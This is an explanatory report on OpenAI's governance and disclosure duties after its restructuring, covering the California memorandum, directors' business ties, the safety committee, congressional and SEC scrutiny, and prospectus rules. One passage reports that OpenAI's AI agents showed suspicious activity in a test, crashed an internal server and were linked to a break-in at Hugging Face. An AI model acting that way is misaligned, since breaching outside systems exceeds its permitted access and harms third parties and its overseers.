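The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the OpenAI Foundation to give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the Group's mission, a charter amendment that weakens the Foundation's Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Each notice must include all material facts, and a notice that omits any of them counts as unfiled. The attorney general can demand more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The Delaware Department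 of Justice describes its own term as advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

This duty of candour is strict, but it is narrow because none of the four events is a related-party transaction. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed its chip contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, when Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. The memorandum did not require OpenAI to notify the state of the contract. If California's attorney general knew about it, he could raise it at one of the regular meetings OpenAI agreed to, which are held quarterly with senior managers and twice a year with members of a Foundation committee.

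OpenAI promised "robust" conflict-of-interest policies without saying what they would contain. Independent directors must form a majority of the Group's board and fill all the seats on its audit, pay and nominating committees. The board decides which of its members count as independent. Directors who sit on both the Group's and the Foundation's boards must take yearly training from outside lawyers and the Group's chief compliance officer on their duties to each.

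The terms on safety are stronger. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and a contract with the Group gives it an approval right over safety decisions. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the Group's board but can attend all its meetings. He receives the information the Group's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. His access under this term depends on executives being candid with those directors, so if management withholds a failed safety test from them, he will not receive it this way either.

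California's promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left no material fact out of the information it supplied. The attorney general could reopen the matter after finding an omission, but by then investors would have paid for their shares. The memorandum sets no fines and requires disputes to be heard in a San Francisco court. OpenAI's deputy general counsel signed it on the organisation's behalf, so no executive personally vouched for the information.

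### Compliance after a year

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics, checked each commitment against the public record in September 2026. The table lists its main findings on disclosure and oversight and one later development.

| Commitment | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| A second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, within a year | OpenAI appointed one on 9 September 2026 |
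| Safety committee can delay or stop releases | Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays |
| Independent majority on the Group's board | Altman is the only executive, but critics question other directors' business ties |
| Conflict-of-interest policy and three independent committees | OpenAI had not disclosed the policy's details or the committees' members |
| Yearly public report on the mission | OpenAI had not yet published the first one |
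| 21 days' notice of major changes | Critics knew of no event that required it |

The new director was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. He was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes this as the bare minimum and suggests a public-relations motive, since OpenAI was being criticised over its safety record at the time. The motive matters less than the board's makeup, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, and Christiano and Kolter would lose any vote on which the other nine agreed. They can still question management, and as directors they can inspect the Foundation's records, which outside critics cannot do.

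Not For Private Gain also found that six of the ten directors in office before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Besides Altman, they include Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards and runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company Quora is a large OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. David Vélez runs Nubank and Robin Vince runs the bank BNY, and both companies buy from OpenAI.

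Some of these ties are more serious than others. A big bank's spending on AI is probably a small part of its costs, so Vince has little reason to let it influence his decisions. Taylor has more at stake because Sierra's products rely on OpenAI's models. Outsiders could judge such cases better if OpenAI named the directors it considers independent and gave its reasons, as the coalition has asked.

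It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about the warning signs before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came to light. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed testing. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

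The memorandum does not list the incidents executives must report or set a deadline for reporting them, so they might have complied with it even if the committee heard nothing. The contract between the Foundation and the Group may be more specific. OpenAI had to give California a copy but has not published it.

### OpenAI's case for the arrangement

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Taylor praised the new structure. The safety committee's record is OpenAI's best evidence that the structure works. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that, besides the two formal delays, the committee had held up other models by asking for more data, and that nobody had objected.

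Kolter's testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 also counts against that claim, although the dismissal lasted only days. But Kolter did not testify about any case in which the committee permanently blocked a release, and he testified two months before the Hugging Face break-in.

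Some critics concede that the states improved the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

OpenAI's argument that shared directors prevent fragmented governance is most convincing on safety, where the directors may consider only the mission, whichever board they are sitting on. It is less convincing on money. The Group must provide the Foundation with staff and technology free of charge, and if the two cannot agree on how much, the Foundation's board decides. This right may be weaker than it looks, because nine of the board's 11 members are also responsible for the Group's costs.

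### Congress and the SEC

In a letter to Altman on 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee said it was investigating whether executives use charitable money to inflate the value of companies in which they hold stakes. Its chairman, James Comer, asked for a briefing, conflict-of-interest policies, and all documents and communications about the audit committee by 22 May.

Comer's letter did not ask directly for a list of Altman's investments or the terms of any deal. The audit committee's papers might contain both, but OpenAI created that committee only after Altman's return. Board papers about his 2022 proposal to work with Helion could therefore fall outside the request.

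OpenAI could decline the letter's request without penalty unless the House committee followed it with a subpoena. But anyone who answered would commit a federal crime by knowingly giving the investigation false information on a material point, even if they were not under oath. The *OpenAI Report Card* mentioned the investigation five months later without reporting a result, and it is unclear whether OpenAI gave the briefing.

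According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, ten Republican attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's history of self-dealing in connection with OpenAI's planned share offering. "Self-dealing" is the critics' word, and no regulator has found that he engaged in it. The SEC was a sensible choice because a company cannot sell shares to the public until its registration statement takes effect, and SEC staff can keep asking questions until they are satisfied with the answers.

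Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the letter from the attorneys general had any effect. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after a company's registration takes effect before publishing its correspondence with the company, so any questions it asked OpenAI about Altman may stay private until after the company lists.

Regulators have used compulsory powers to investigate safety and privacy at AI labs. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT's users. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and privacy. Neither inquiry is about executives' investments, but the documents could show what executives told directors about an incident.

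### What investors ask before they pay

A large investor can refuse to pay until it gets answers. Its lawyers typically send the company's directors and officers a questionnaire much like the one a board uses to check independence. The company then gives warranties, which are statements of fact written into the contract. One common warranty is that an attached schedule lists every deal with an insider. After the investment, information rights entitle the investor to regular accounts, and some investors can also send an observer to board meetings.

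In the earlier invented example, a lab's chief executive owned 30% of a chip supplier. If the schedule omits that stake, an investor can claim damages for breach of warranty without proving that anyone meant to deceive. This is much easier than proving fraud on the board. Warranties can also help an investor defend itself against outsiders' claims, such as Musk's claim against Microsoft.

The company usually pays the damages for a false warranty, so the loss often falls on the wrong people. If a lab owed an investor $100 million and the investor held 10% of its shares, the investor would in effect bear $10 million of its own compensation. A charity with 26% would bear $26 million, even if the executive had misled the charity too. To avoid this, an investor can ask the executive for a personal warranty, but a founder with several eager investors can refuse.

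Contracts can also set the cost of a breach in advance. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which the chip maker Broadcom accepts notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those Anthropic issues during what the agreement calls a Breach Period carry 13%, which adds $40 million a year for every $1 billion of notes. A lender worried about hidden conflicts could charge a similar penalty if the borrower's list of insiders' deals is false.

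The company and the investor usually keep these answers confidential. An investor might learn of the chief executive's stake from a questionnaire that the lab's own directors have never seen. Employees who receive shares as pay rarely have the bargaining power to demand the same information.

### What a prospectus must disclose

Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rules, requires a company to describe in its prospectus any deal worth more than $120,000, including one currently proposed, in which a related person has a direct or indirect material interest. The SEC set that threshold in 2006. Related persons include directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and the immediate family members of any of them.

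The company must name the person, explain the interest, and give the approximate value of both the deal and the person's share in it, calculated without regard to profit. For the $200 million chip contract, the company would normally report the chief executive's 30% share as $60 million, although the executive's share of the expected profit was $12 million. The company must also describe how it reviews such deals and identify any recent ones that were not reviewed or that broke its policy. It does not have to report how each director voted or what the directors knew.

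Under Item 404, an interest does not count as material if it arises only from owning shares in the other company and all the related persons together hold less than 10% of it. An interest that arises only from being a director of that company does not count either.

Applied to OpenAI, these rules would probably bring out some conflicts and leave others hidden:

- Altman's stake of roughly a third in Helion is far above 10%, so OpenAI would have to describe any Helion deal worth more than $120,000. It might argue about the value of a right to buy power that it has never used.
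- Altman's Cerebras shares were worth $3.2 million in a company valued at $23 billion, or about 0.01%. OpenAI could probably leave them out, despite the size of the chip contract.
- Taylor runs Sierra, so the exception for directors and small shareholders would not cover him. OpenAI would have to decide whether his interest in their dealings was material.
- OpenAI reportedly rejected the proposal to invest $500 million in Helion. If the proposal is dead, Item 404 does not require OpenAI to mention it.

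The Helion proposal shows the rule's main limit, which is that investors learn only about completed and pending deals. A board judging whether to trust its chief executive would also want to know about deals the executive pushed for but failed to get.

The filing date also affects which deals must be disclosed, because a prospectus must cover the last three full financial years as well as the current one. If OpenAI files publicly in 2027 with accounts for 2026, it must go back to January 2024, which would include both the first Helion agreement and the Reddit deal. If it waits until 2028, it could omit a 2024 deal that had already ended.

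### Liability for what a prospectus leaves out

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of a security sue if its registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that it needed to include. They generally don't have to prove that anyone intended to mislead them. The company has almost no defence if the error was material. Its directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably. Directors can therefore be liable for a related-party deal missing from the prospectus even if they knew nothing about it, which gives them a strong reason to question executives before signing.

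Section 11 covers only losses below the offering price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). If, hypothetically, the prospectus contained an error, someone who bought at $111.50 and sold at $90 would recover nothing. If they sold at $60 instead, they could claim up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall that the defendants could show had other causes. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the error or should have, and within three years of the offering. Wilful violations are also crimes.

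SEC staff review a prospectus but do not certify it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The staff can ask about an unusual contract in the filing, but they are unlikely to discover a stake that an executive has hidden from the company's own lawyers.

### The filings of Anthropic and OpenAI

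Anthropic and OpenAI both began by filing drafts confidentially with the SEC. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed its plans on 1 June 2026 and OpenAI followed a week later. SEC staff can read a confidential draft but investors cannot, and section 11 does not apply to it. The company must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing on 26 October, 21 weeks after its first disclosure. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The public had 24 days to study the documents before trading began.

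Those documents set out who controls the company. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of its directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Rijo found two further agreements that give the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes attached to two charities' shares. An investor would want to know this because the charities would otherwise appear to vote independently.

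Anthropic also published its financing agreements with Google, Amazon and Broadcom, but blacked out large parts. Readers can see that Google may tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, but not what the targets are. SEC rules allow a company to withhold contract terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential. The company makes the first decision about what is material, much as an executive does when briefing a board.

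OpenAI had published no prospectus by early December 2026. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reportedly told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Brockman said in November that he expected it to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until OpenAI files publicly, people outside the company have no Item 404 account of its leaders' interests and must rely on trial exhibits and leaks.

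### How the routes compare

| Route | Who sees the information | When | If it is false or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreements with the states | The attorneys general; the public gets a yearly report | At least 21 days before certain changes, and at regular meetings | An incomplete notice does not count, and California can reopen its decision |
| Congressional request | The committee, and the public if it publishes | By a deadline the company may miss | Knowing lies are a crime, but ignoring a letter is not |
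| Private investment | The investor, usually in confidence | Before it pays | Damages, often from the company |
| Prospectus | Everyone | At least 15 days before the sales presentations, but perhaps years after a deal | Buyers can sue without proving intent |

None of these routes ensures that the directors voting on a conflicted deal get the facts before they vote. Preparing for a listing can help, because the company's lawyers can't write the Item 404 section without asking every director and executive officer about their holdings and family ties. A board can ask the same questions every year, whether or not the company plans to sell shares.
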